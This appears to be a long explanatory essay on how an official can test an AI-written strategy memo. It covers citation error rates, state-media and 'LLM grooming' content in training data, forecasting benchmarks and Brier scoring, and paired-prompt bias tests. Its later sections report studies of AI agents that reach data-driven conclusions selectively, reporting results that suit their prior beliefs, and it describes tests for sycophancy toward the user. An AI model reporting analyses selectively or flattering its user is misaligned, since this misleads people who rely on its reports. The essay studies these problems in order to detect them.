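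Human judges have found high rates too. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, in 31% of the answers. This figure is not directly comparable with the range in *DeepTRACE* because it covers ordinary chatbot answers rather than research reports, and counts answers with a problem rather than faulty citations.

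An official who asks the AI system to find the original source still needs to open the document it returns. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar tested eight AI search tools on a similar task. They gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Those tools are old by now, and their successors may do much better, but their results still need this check.

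If each citation has an 80% chance of being accurate, and errors occur independently, a memo with ten citations has only about an 11% chance of having no citation errors. One bad citation is therefore a poor reason to reject a whole memo. A short run of accurate citations is also weak evidence that the system is reliable. An official who checks 20 randomly chosen citations and finds no errors still cannot rule out an error rate of about 14%. It makes more sense to check every citation for the claims the recommendation depends on, and to sample the rest.

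### State media in the training data

Checking citations cannot reveal what a model learned in training, because a sentence based on training data may have no citation. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated how far governments have shaped that data. They gathered about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models.

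About 3.1 million documents matched. They made up only 1.64% of the Chinese text, but outnumbered the documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked those sites would therefore leave most of the copied wording in place, and a reader who counted websites would find many apparent sources for text that one office had written.

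Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested the models indirectly. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. This suggests that the models had seen the material, but it doesn't show that it changed their answers.

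To test for an effect, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13b, a small model with public weights, on three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web pages. Each set made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, and scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

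Commercial models showed a pattern that fits this. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language each prompt had used. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that did not concern China. Among 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free.

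The training experiment is the best evidence here that state media cause the slant, but Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text beforehand, and outsiders cannot tell how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. Another possible explanation for the differences between languages is that people who write in Chinese think better of China's government than people who write in English, even when their writing isn't scripted. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive and rely on all of them together. That seems fair, though the size of the effect in any commercial model remains unknown.

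Messing, one of the co-authors, has since repeated the main tests on newer models. He found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and answers that favour the government, so the pattern has persisted. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases. But they completed more of the ordinary web phrases too, so part of the increase may come from larger models memorising more text of all kinds.

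The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, puts the state-media share of web data at up to 17.8% for Uyghur. If A controls its press and few foreigners write in its language, the memo's claim that A's leaders find the status quo tolerable may come from years of state-media editorials. If the official asks the model for its source, the model may search for a supporting document then, and that document may not be the reason it made the claim.

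### Sites written for chatbots

State media write mostly for people, but the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, seems to publish articles to fill the training data of language models, a tactic critics call "LLM grooming". *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model, cites investigations that counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. The aim is inferred from the network's behaviour, and the volume of articles does not show that the tactic works.

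In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit testing whether chatbots repeated the network's false stories. It put 15 of the stories to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33% of the 450 responses.

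In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a much less alarming conclusion. They found little evidence of successful grooming in 416 responses from four chatbots. Only 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. They suggested that chatbots refer to these sites when reliable outlets have published little on a topic.

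Much of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from the questions. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the falsehood or asked for help with it, which is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses but a poor guide to what ordinary users will see. The studies also used different chatbots, different false stories and different rules for what counted as repeating one. NewsGuard's 33% includes responses that repeated a story without linking to the network, and a chatbot could have picked up that story elsewhere. The two studies are much closer on the share of responses that linked to the network's articles, at about 12% (56 responses) for NewsGuard and 8% for the other study. Neither figure is an estimate for chatbots in general, since both studies chose topics on which the network had been active.

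The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles has the best chance of reaching a chatbot where nobody else has written anything, so gaps in coverage may be why the flooding works. But they have different remedies. Developers can block known sites, but someone has to do the reporting to fill a gap. TildeOpen's developers went further than blocking sites and filtered Russian-language text by topic. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses other views on some subjects, which leaves the state's view over-represented on the web.

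B's official should be most careful with obscure claims. Many reporters cover a summit between great powers, but perhaps only A's state media cover the harbour where A is supposed to be assembling its fleet. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, expects AI-generated text and images to make this problem much worse, including fake satellite pictures of deployments that never happened. He wants the US military to rely more on trained people who report what they have seen on the ground. He does not measure how much fake material now reaches military systems, and he runs an advisory firm in this field. Still, a person who has counted the ships at the harbour is a source that does not depend on the web. For the same reason, the official should get satellite images from the company that took them rather than from a post online.

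### When the facts hold up

Suppose B's official has done all this. The memo now gives 12 landing ships instead of 14, satellite images confirm the number, and an analyst has rerun the comparison of past pacts and got the same result. The official can rely on both claims but hasn't tested the inference from them to the pact's effect. Distant powers may prefer to sign pacts with states they don't expect to have to defend. If so, a dataset with no errors would show fewer attacks after pacts even if the pacts deterred nobody.

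Even if the chatbot had been right about what was on board the Chinese ship, officials would still have had to judge whether seizing it was worth the risk of a fight with China.

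## Using forecasts as a partial track record

B's official can settle the memo's first two claims with documents and data, but has to wait for events to check claim 3, a 15% chance that A blockades B within 12 months. The official can learn something about the forecaster sooner by asking the same model dozens of questions with earlier deadlines and scoring its answers. Those scores would be a track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years scoring human experts' political predictions, and his method needs little change for a machine.

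### Writing a question that events can answer

The word "blockade" is too vague to score. A usable version of the question might be: "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will A's navy or coastguard turn back at least 20 merchant ships bound for B's ports within any seven days, according to the weekly bulletin of a named marine insurer?" This specifies the actor, the act, the threshold, the period and the source. The question also needs a rule for awkward cases, such as the insurer ceasing to publish, and someone other than the forecaster to apply it. A typical question on Metaculus, a platform that runs forecasting tournaments, is whether OpenAI will file a particular form with the US financial regulator before 15 March 2026. Metaculus leaves questions out of its comparisons if it had to annul them or had trouble resolving them.

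A precisely worded question can miss the outcome that matters. If the threshold is 20 ships a week and A turns back 19 a week for months, the answer is "no" even while B's shops run out of fuel. Asking the question at thresholds of 5, 20 and 100 ships reduces this problem, though the three forecasts will tend to be right or wrong together.

Claim 5, that A's leaders find the status quo tolerable, has no date and no threshold. The official can work out what would probably happen this year if it were true and if it were false, then ask the model to forecast those events. Will A's next defence budget rise by more than 10%? Will A recall its ambassador before 1 June? Will its legislature pass a law claiming B's waters by the end of September? A question is useful only if the probability of a yes clearly depends on whether claim 5 is true. The answers won't settle claim 5, but a model with an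 accurate picture of A's leaders should forecast them better than one without.

The official should write down each forecast before the outcome, with the date, the prompt and the exact version of the model.

### Scoring the answers

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

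Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The memo's 15% forecast will score 0.15² = 0.0225 if there is no blockade and 0.85² = 0.7225 if there is one.

The second number is a poor score, but events with a 15% chance still happen about one time in seven. Suppose a rival model's forecast had been 30%. It would score 0.09 after a peaceful year and 0.49 after a blockade. A peaceful year favours the memo's model only slightly, because such a year had an 85% chance under that model and a 70% chance under the rival. An official who began by thinking either model equally likely to be the better guide should then put about 55% on the memo's model. A blockade would move the official further, to about 67% for the rival, which is still far from proof.

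Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards honesty. If the true chance is 15%, a forecast of 15% has an expected score of 0.1275, while a forecast of 0% or 30% has a worse expected score of 0.15. Without the squaring, a forecast of 0% would have the best expected score.

Forecasts are well calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of events given a 70% chance happen. Someone can be well calibrated without knowing much. Suppose 10 of 20 events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another says 90% for ten of the events, nine of which happen, and 10% for the other ten, one of which happens. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09, because these forecasts better separate the events that happen from those that don't.

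How many questions does it take to tell a better forecaster from a worse one? Suppose two models answer the same questions, one with a mean score of 0.15 and the other with 0.18, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The difference of 0.03 reaches the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors when

N = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.03)² ≈ 96

So it takes about 100 shared questions, and about 200 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If A attacks in March, thirty questions about A's ships, budget and diplomats may resolve the same way for the same reason, and the official will have learned much less than from thirty independent questions. It is better to include questions about A's other neighbours and about similar rivalries elsewhere.

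### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems for probabilities of events that have not yet happened. ForecastBench compares the systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

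Metaculus has a tougher test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, give this year's results. Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup that anyone can enter, and an AI won it for the first time on 5 September, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times.

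| Comparison | Date | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | July 2026, against human forecasts from July 2024 | 39 superforecasters, with 578 of their questions resolved | Best AI system not distinguishable from them (p = 0.41) |
| Metaculus, spring | January to May 2026 | 10 professionals, 99 shared questions | Bot team behind by 1.25 points a question (95% interval: 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead) |
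| Metaculus, summer | Summer 2026 | 10 professionals, top 10 of 274 bots | Bot team behind by 0.26 points (p = 0.935) |
| Metaculus Cup | Ended 5 September 2026 | Hundreds of entrants | AI systems first, second and fifth |

The gap between bots and professionals has narrowed quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the professionals by 20 points a question. As recently as February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would not pass its professionals until the middle of 2027. The models haven't clearly passed them yet. Neither of this year's tournaments could show that the professionals were better, but that doesn't show that the two are equal. In the spring, the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, though the bots often won by larger margins. In the summer, four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

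The Cup is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and its rules give the most points to entrants whose forecasts are closest to the outcome for longest, which may favor a machine that can update every forecast daily. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, calls such tournaments "exhibition results" rather than stringent contests.

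ForecastBench has a different weakness. Its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, but the AI systems have answered later questions, so comparing them depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas teams that discuss and revise do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI, but the point about teams is based on randomised trials.

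It is also unclear how much of the AI systems' success is their own. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see a ten-day-old price or crowd estimate before they answer them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, compared 527 entries with the price they had seen. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and that none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. On ForecastBench's scale, where constant 50% answers score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, repeating the price would score about 71. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and the best AI system 76.6. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools of the leading entries, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. B's official may well be asking about a danger on which nobody is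 trading, and a record that a model built with access to prices could then overstate its ability. The Metaculus tournaments are more reassuring on this point, because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

The systems at the top of these tables also differ from the chatbot that wrote the memo. Most are specialised and run several models and searches for each question. Metaculus enters dozens of general-purpose models with one standard prompt and a news feed, and in the spring none of them reached the top ten. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised ones, so the gap may not last long. Until it closes, the official needs the forecasting record of the chatbot that wrote the memo.

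Forecasting benchmarks rarely score geopolitics separately. Metaculus includes it among its topics but breaks down the spring results by question format. ForecastBench separates market questions from those it generates from databases, one of which records armed conflicts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents three AI firms' forecasts of political events alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, so their accuracy can be compared directly as the outcomes become known.

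### Why testing on past events leaks

An official who doesn't want to wait for 100 questions to resolve could back-test the model by asking it to forecast last year's events. Forecasting firms find this useful because they can give an AI system a snapshot of old data, change its instructions and run the same questions again. Back-testing is much less useful as a track record, because the model may have access to the answers.

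Testing a model on past events can leak the outcomes to it, most obviously through its training data. A model trained on text that reports an election result may appear to predict it, and telling the model to ignore the result does not reliably fix this. A model that can search the web may also find a page that carries an old date but contains later edits. Hindsight can affect the questions too, since someone writing questions about 2024 in 2026 will tend to think of things that happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis by Metaculus, says that many papers claiming superhuman forecasting from back-tests acknowledge leakage, and it does not accept them as conclusive.

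In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tried to avoid the problem by testing models on a war that began after the models were trained. The paper, dated 18 March 2026, covers the first days of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Li and colleagues chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what would follow, so that they could later check the answers against events. For each moment, they gave five models only news articles published before it, up to 480,000 characters from 12 outlets, and asked for an analysis and a probability. Each model answered each question once.

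This is a much better defence than asking a model to forget, but one published answer suggests that later news still reached the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked whether Iran would retaliate, as of the first American and Israeli strikes on 28 February. It answered 95%, citing Iranian missile strikes on American bases that had already taken place. It also named a new supreme leader, whose appointment the study's own timeline dates to 3 March. This may have happened because news sites often update articles under their original time stamps, though the paper does not mention the problem. The defence will also stop working for newer models, because developers will train them on articles about the war.

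The first of Li and colleagues' three main findings is that the models often reasoned well about strategy, looking past rhetoric to military deployments, incentives and material limits. Before the war began, for example, Claude argued that the American build-up had become so large that the president would lose his credibility if he withdrew without concessions. All five models put the chance of American strikes at between 75% and 90%, and the strikes came the next day. Still, people judged the quality of the reasoning by reading the answers, and a model can produce impressive reasoning for a forecast that fails.

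The models also did better on economics than on politics. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.79 on economic shocks and 0.67 on political signalling, with 0.72 overall. This fits the idea that markets are more regular than the intentions of governments. But the comparison is based on nine economic questions and seven political ones, and some of the economic questions were easy, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile.

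The third is that the models' accounts changed as the war went on. They first predicted a quick settlement, and later a long war of attrition ending in an untidy ceasefire. A sensible analyst given the same news would also have revised their forecast, so the change shows that the models respond to evidence, but not that they predicted events in advance.

The scores need careful reading because the measure can reward overconfidence. Li and colleagues subtracted the average gap between forecast and outcome from 1, without squaring the gaps. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.58, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.70. They acknowledge this problem and use the scores to support a qualitative study, not to rank models. They also give no human score for comparison.

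The study's questions show why resolution rules matter. Many use "likely" or "could" without stating a deadline. One was whether Iran was likely to withdraw from its "nuclear non-proliferation commitments". Iran had not done so when the study closed, and the models' average score was only 0.18, meaning they had put the chance of withdrawal at about 82% on average. Claude had argued that a formal withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty was unlikely, yet its score implies that it put the probability of withdrawal at 66%. It may have counted lesser breaches as withdrawal. A question that named the treaty and a date would have shown whether Claude had misjudged Iran or read the wording differently.

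### From good forecasts to good advice

Suppose the memo's model has answered 200 well-written forecasting questions about A and its region, more accurately than either the base rates or the ministry's analysts. Does this give B's official a reason to trust the model's recommendation?

A model's forecasting record gives some evidence about its judgment on questions that can't be tested. In Nguyen's terms, forecasting is a testable domain linked to an untestable one. The link is closer than the one between strategy and ship counts, because the case for signing a pact depends directly on how likely an attack is. A government that chooses a policy is also relying on a prediction of what will happen next, whether or not anyone writes the probabilities down. A bad record is especially informative. If a model can't tell which border incidents will escalate, its views on deterrence deserve little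 weight, however well it argues for them.

The inference from a good record is weaker, partly because tournaments need questions that resolve within months from a source that everyone accepts. The Cup's horizon is four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* observed in April that the resolved questions on ForecastBench were mostly those with the shortest horizons. A pact may bind B for thirty years, and no tournament can test within months whether the distant power will still honour it after two changes of government.

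Evidence about longer forecasts is thin, and nearly all of it concerns people. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Skill therefore seems to last beyond a few weeks, although accuracy falls with distance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions that they had answered in 2022 and that had resolved by the middle of 2025. Overall, superforecasters, who had proven records on short questions, were about as accurate as subject specialists, at least on questions two or three years away. No comparable test exists for AI systems. A forecaster at Mantic, one of the AI firms, thinks human judgement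 still has an edge over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

A forecaster with a good general record can also do badly in a particular field. Astral Codex Ten points out that superforecasters and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. One explanation is that their usual method, starting from how often something has happened in the past and adjusting a little, works badly when the past is a poor guide. Another is that these misses amount to a single error, since different AI abilities tend to advance together. Either problem could also affect forecasts of an unprecedented military build-up.

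Claim 4, that a pact would halve the risk, is harder to check because it compares two forecasts, one of which will never resolve. AI systems also seem to do significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, which relays conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute found this in a test about a year earlier. The staff expect gradual improvement and were working on a new test.

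Even perfect conditional forecasts can give the wrong advice. Suppose there is an even chance that A will mobilise this spring, and B will sign the pact if A mobilises but not otherwise. After a mobilisation, the risk of a blockade is 40% without the pact and 20% with it. If A doesn't mobilise, the risk is 5%. A perfect forecaster asked today will say that the chance of a blockade is 20% if B signs and 5% if it doesn't. Both numbers are correct and would prove well calibrated over many similar cases. Yet someone comparing them could conclude that the pact quadruples the risk, when signing it after a mobilisation actually halves the risk.

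The remedy is to ask for separate forecasts with and without mobilisation, and to do the same for every other circumstance that affects both A's decision and B's. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for human forecasters, but an AI system could work through them all. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something like this, and that no studies show how well it works. The method fails if the list omits a circumstance that matters, and in a crisis that circumstance may be secret. The Forecasting Research Institute is now studying causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This should at least show how much worse AI systems are at causal questions than at ordinary ones, though the gap may differ in size in the real world.

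Finally, a forecaster can do well without knowing why anything happens. In its standard prompt, Metaculus reminds models that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for winning tournaments. But if two rivals go to war once in 30 years, a model that knows nothing about them and gives war a 3% chance every year will have a mean Brier score of about 0.032, which looks very good. An analyst who understands the rivalry, and who says 40% in the year of the war and 3% in the others, will score about 0.013. The whole difference comes from that one year, yet a strategist is useful to B mainly for foreseeing that war and knowing what might prevent it.

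So the model's 200 good answers justify relying on its next forecast if that forecast is of the same kind, covers a similar period and comes from the same version of the system. They are also a reason to prefer its advice to that of a model with a worse record, other things being equal. But they offer very little support for its estimate of what a pact would do, and none for how it weighs B's safety against B's autonomy.

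Even a good forecasting record leaves a lot uncertain. The memo put the chance of a blockade at 15% and assumed a pact would halve it, so signing was worthwhile only if a blockade would be at least about 13 times as bad as the pact's drawbacks. A good record might narrow the estimated chance of a blockade to between 10% and 20%, which would put that threshold between 10 and 20 times. But if a pact would cut the 15% chance by only a tenth, the threshold would be about 67 times.

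## Changing names, wording and language to expose bias

B's official can never test the memo's claim that a pact would halve the risk of a blockade, but can check whether the advice depends on details that should make no difference. In a paired-prompt test, the official asks the same question twice, changing one irrelevant feature such as a country's name, and compares the answers. The official doesn't need to know the correct answer to see whether the two differ.

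Suppose the official gives the model a short dossier with the ship count, the past cases and the terms of the pact, and asks whether B should sign. In one version, the threatening neighbour is named China and the distant protector is named the United States. The other version swaps the two names and changes nothing else, not even the order of the paragraphs.

A language model's answers vary from run to run even when the prompt doesn't change, so a single pair proves very little. The official therefore runs each version 30 times, always in a new conversation. Say the model advises signing in 21 runs when the protector is the United States and in 12 when it is China. Those shares are 70% and 40%, a gap of 30 points. With n runs of each version, the 95% interval is

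gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

which here gives about 6 to 54 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the official still can't tell whether the names matter slightly or enormously. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points would take about 390 runs of each version. No human adviser would put up with that, and one who did would remember the earlier versions.

The official should choose the names before seeing any results, because someone who tries 20 harmless changes will find, on average, one that crosses the usual significance threshold by luck. A gap of zero also doesn't rule out bias. If the model recommends pacts to nearly everyone, it will do so under both sets of names, and the test will miss that bias.

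A large gap may also reflect real differences between the countries. The United States has dozens of treaty allies and a long record of dealing with them, while China has a formal defence treaty only with North Korea. This is some reason to expect the two to act differently as protectors. The person running the test therefore has to judge whether the name should matter.

### Identical data under different labels

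Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, ran a much larger test of this kind on four AI agents, which are systems that can write and run their own code. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, from rival American companies, along with GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four received invented datasets whose numbers stayed the same while the labels changed.

In the geopolitical task, the agents had 843 records: 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs. They had to estimate the probability that an attacker would win decisively against an island in 2028, and say whether it was above 50%. The attacker and the island were labelled China and Taiwan, State A and State B, or Turkey and Cyprus. The true probability was always 58%, but some records supported an estimate above 50% and others an estimate below it, so the answer depended on how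 an agent weighed them.

In the election task, the agents judged whether fraud had moved the margin by more than half a point, using returns labelled as coming from the United States, "Country X" or Venezuela. The true shift was about 0.9 points. In the medical task, they judged whether COVID-19 vaccination, "Exposure X" or alcohol caused throat cancer. The experiment used ten versions of each dataset and five runs of every combination, for a total of 1,800 runs.

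Yang measured the agents' prior beliefs separately by having each agent pick the more likely of two statements 162 times per domain, with the wording and order varied. All four rated fraud as more likely in Venezuela than in the United States, and a decisive victory as more likely for Turkey over Cyprus than for China over Taiwan. They also rated alcohol as a more likely cause of throat cancer than vaccination. The only exception to the expected order was that GPT-5.6 Sol rated the unnamed attacker's chances lowest of the three.

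The conclusions from the data shifted in the same direction as these beliefs. In all three domains, the agents as a group answered "yes" most often under the label that made that answer seem likely beforehand, and least often under the label that made it seem unlikely. The biggest shifts were in medicine, where Claude, Gemini and GLM answered "yes" 84, 70 and 88 percentage points more often for alcohol than for vaccination. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no answers barely changed in medicine and geopolitics, though the labels still affected its findings on election fraud. Its reasoning records show that it often chose a rule for the analysis and kept to it regardless of the intermediate results, which may explain why its answers changed less.

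Yang also examined the agents' commands in the medical task, because a shift in the conclusion doesn't show how an agent reached it. In one design, the exposure was harmful. The correct analysis adjusted only for patients' characteristics before exposure, and adding doctor visits and medicines recorded afterwards hid much of the harm. After it first ran the correct analysis, Claude ran an average of about one more command when the exposure was alcohol and about 4.5 more when it was vaccination. It ended up preferring an analysis that included the later variables in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccination runs.

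Yang then reversed the design, so that the exposure was harmless and the same faulty adjustment made it look harmful. Gemini and GLM now preferred the faulty analysis in 12% and 20% of alcohol runs, respectively, and in no vaccination runs. If the agents had simply believed that the later variables belonged in a study of vaccines, this preference should not have flipped. It looks more like motivated reasoning, which means selectively seeking or using evidence that favours a conclusion one already holds.

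Yang calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right. In the reversed design, Claude ran about as many further commands for alcohol (1.65) as for vaccination (1.52), and it never preferred the faulty analysis. Extra checking also isn't a fault in itself, since an epidemiologist who found that a vaccine nearly doubled the odds of throat cancer ought to look for a mistake before publishing. The signs of selective search were weaker in the election and geopolitical tasks, so the results from the medical records are a poor basis for claims about how agents analyse Taiwan.

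More specific instructions reduced the bias but did not remove it. On the original medical task, GLM-5.2 found harm in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccination runs, a gap of 88 points, even though the numbers were identical. Telling it to estimate the total causal effect reduced the gap to 72 points. Also making clear that the visits and medicines came after the exposure reduced it to 54 points, which is still very large.

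### Whether an agent should use what it already believes

The agents have a good defence. Suppose B's official learns that A has been stockpiling fuel at its naval bases, and that this is ten times as likely if A is preparing a blockade as if it isn't. An analyst who had put the chance that A is preparing a blockade at 5% should now put it at about 34%, and one who had put it at 30% should now put it at about 81%. Both have followed Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and they disagree only because their initial estimates differed. An agent that doubts a single dataset linking vaccination to throat cancer is likewise drawing on everything else it has learned about vaccines, and with real data that doubt would usually help it.

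The user never sees the agent's starting point. An official who asks what a dataset shows instead gets a mixture of the data and the agent's opinion of the country. The official may also count A's reputation for aggression twice. If that reputation has already raised both the official's estimate and the agent's, only the factor of ten is new evidence, and treating the agent's 81% as new counts the reputation again.

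B's official can ask the agent for its probability before the agent opens the data, and then ask how much the data should change the estimate of someone who started with a different probability. It also makes sense to run the analysis with the names removed and have people who know A add their knowledge afterwards. Removing names won't always hide a famous crisis, because the model may recognise it from the dates and the ships. An answer given without names isn't necessarily neutral or correct, either. In Yang's reversed medical design, where the right answer was always "no", GLM-5.2 answered "yes" in 52% of the runs on the unnamed exposure.

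### Many defensible analyses of one dataset

The memo's claim that fewer attacks followed defence pacts came from one analysis of one dataset. Another analyst might have counted only wars, dropped the nineteenth century or treated vague promises of help as pacts. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called these many reasonable choices the "garden of forking paths". An analyst can make such choices and reach a false finding without intending to cheat.

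Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs and compared how they analysed data. For one question, whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, they gave half the agents an instruction describing a pro-immigration view and the other half one describing an anti-immigration view. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The agents tended to report effects that suited their assigned beliefs, and the gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes.

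In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results. One agent with the anti-immigration belief saw a small negative effect and took it as a consistent finding. A pro-immigration agent saw almost the same effect, attributed it to differences between countries, and planned to adjust for them. The groups' results moved further apart with each round. The agents then picked final results that were, on average, closer to their beliefs than the results of the models in their last round.

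Reading the finished reports would not have exposed this. Across all four questions in the study, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reported analyses. In a sample of 40, three reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training checked each analysis, and a majority passed 31 of them. These reviewers agreed only weakly, at 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so a pass from any one of them is modest evidence of quality. They also saw summaries rather than the record of discarded models, which contained the evidence of selection.

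Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with other results that competent analysts could have obtained from the same data. Let t₀ be the reported result and T the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones. The "m-value" is

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

Suppose the official has agents run 400 defensible analyses of the data on pacts, and 12 of them find a reduction in attacks at least as large as the memo's. Then m is 2 × 12/400, or 0.06, and the memo has reported nearly the most favourable result available. The comparison set for the immigration question cost only about $100 and contained 4,392 analyses. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate, but the middle 95% ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one.

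An unusual result may still be right. If most agents make the same mistake, the correct analysis will have a low m-value. The m-value also depends on which analyses the reviewers include in the comparison. Finding out which choice reverses the conclusion is probably more useful. On immigration, the most important choice was whether to count the immigrants living in a country or those newly arriving. An official with no statistical training can understand that choice and ask which count fits the question.

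### Contradictions, flattery and stated reasons

Probabilities have to fit together, which gives the official another test that needs no outcomes. If the model puts the chance of a blockade at 15% within 12 months and, in a separate conversation, at 12% within 24 months, at least one answer is wrong. Less obvious contradictions take a little arithmetic. Suppose the model gives a 40% chance that B signs, an 8% chance of a blockade if it does and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance must then be

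0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 15% = 12.2%

If the model answers 20% when asked directly, no probability of signing can produce that figure, because the total has to lie between 8% and 15%.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues measured contradictions between a model's forecasts by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on them. They found that more consistent forecasters also tended to score better once events had resolved, so the check gives some early evidence of accuracy. That evidence is limited, because a model that puts the chance of a blockade at zero under every condition is perfectly consistent but would be a dangerous adviser. Each question also needs a separate conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answers may make the new ones match.

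Testing for sycophancy takes another pair of prompts, in which the official mentions being inclined either to sign or to refuse. Advice that follows the inclination looks like flattery, but a knowledgeable official's view can also be real evidence about what B should do. A third version helps separate these explanations by attributing the same view to an equally experienced colleague. If the advice shifts more when the view is the official's own than when it is the colleague's, the official's expertise can't explain the difference.

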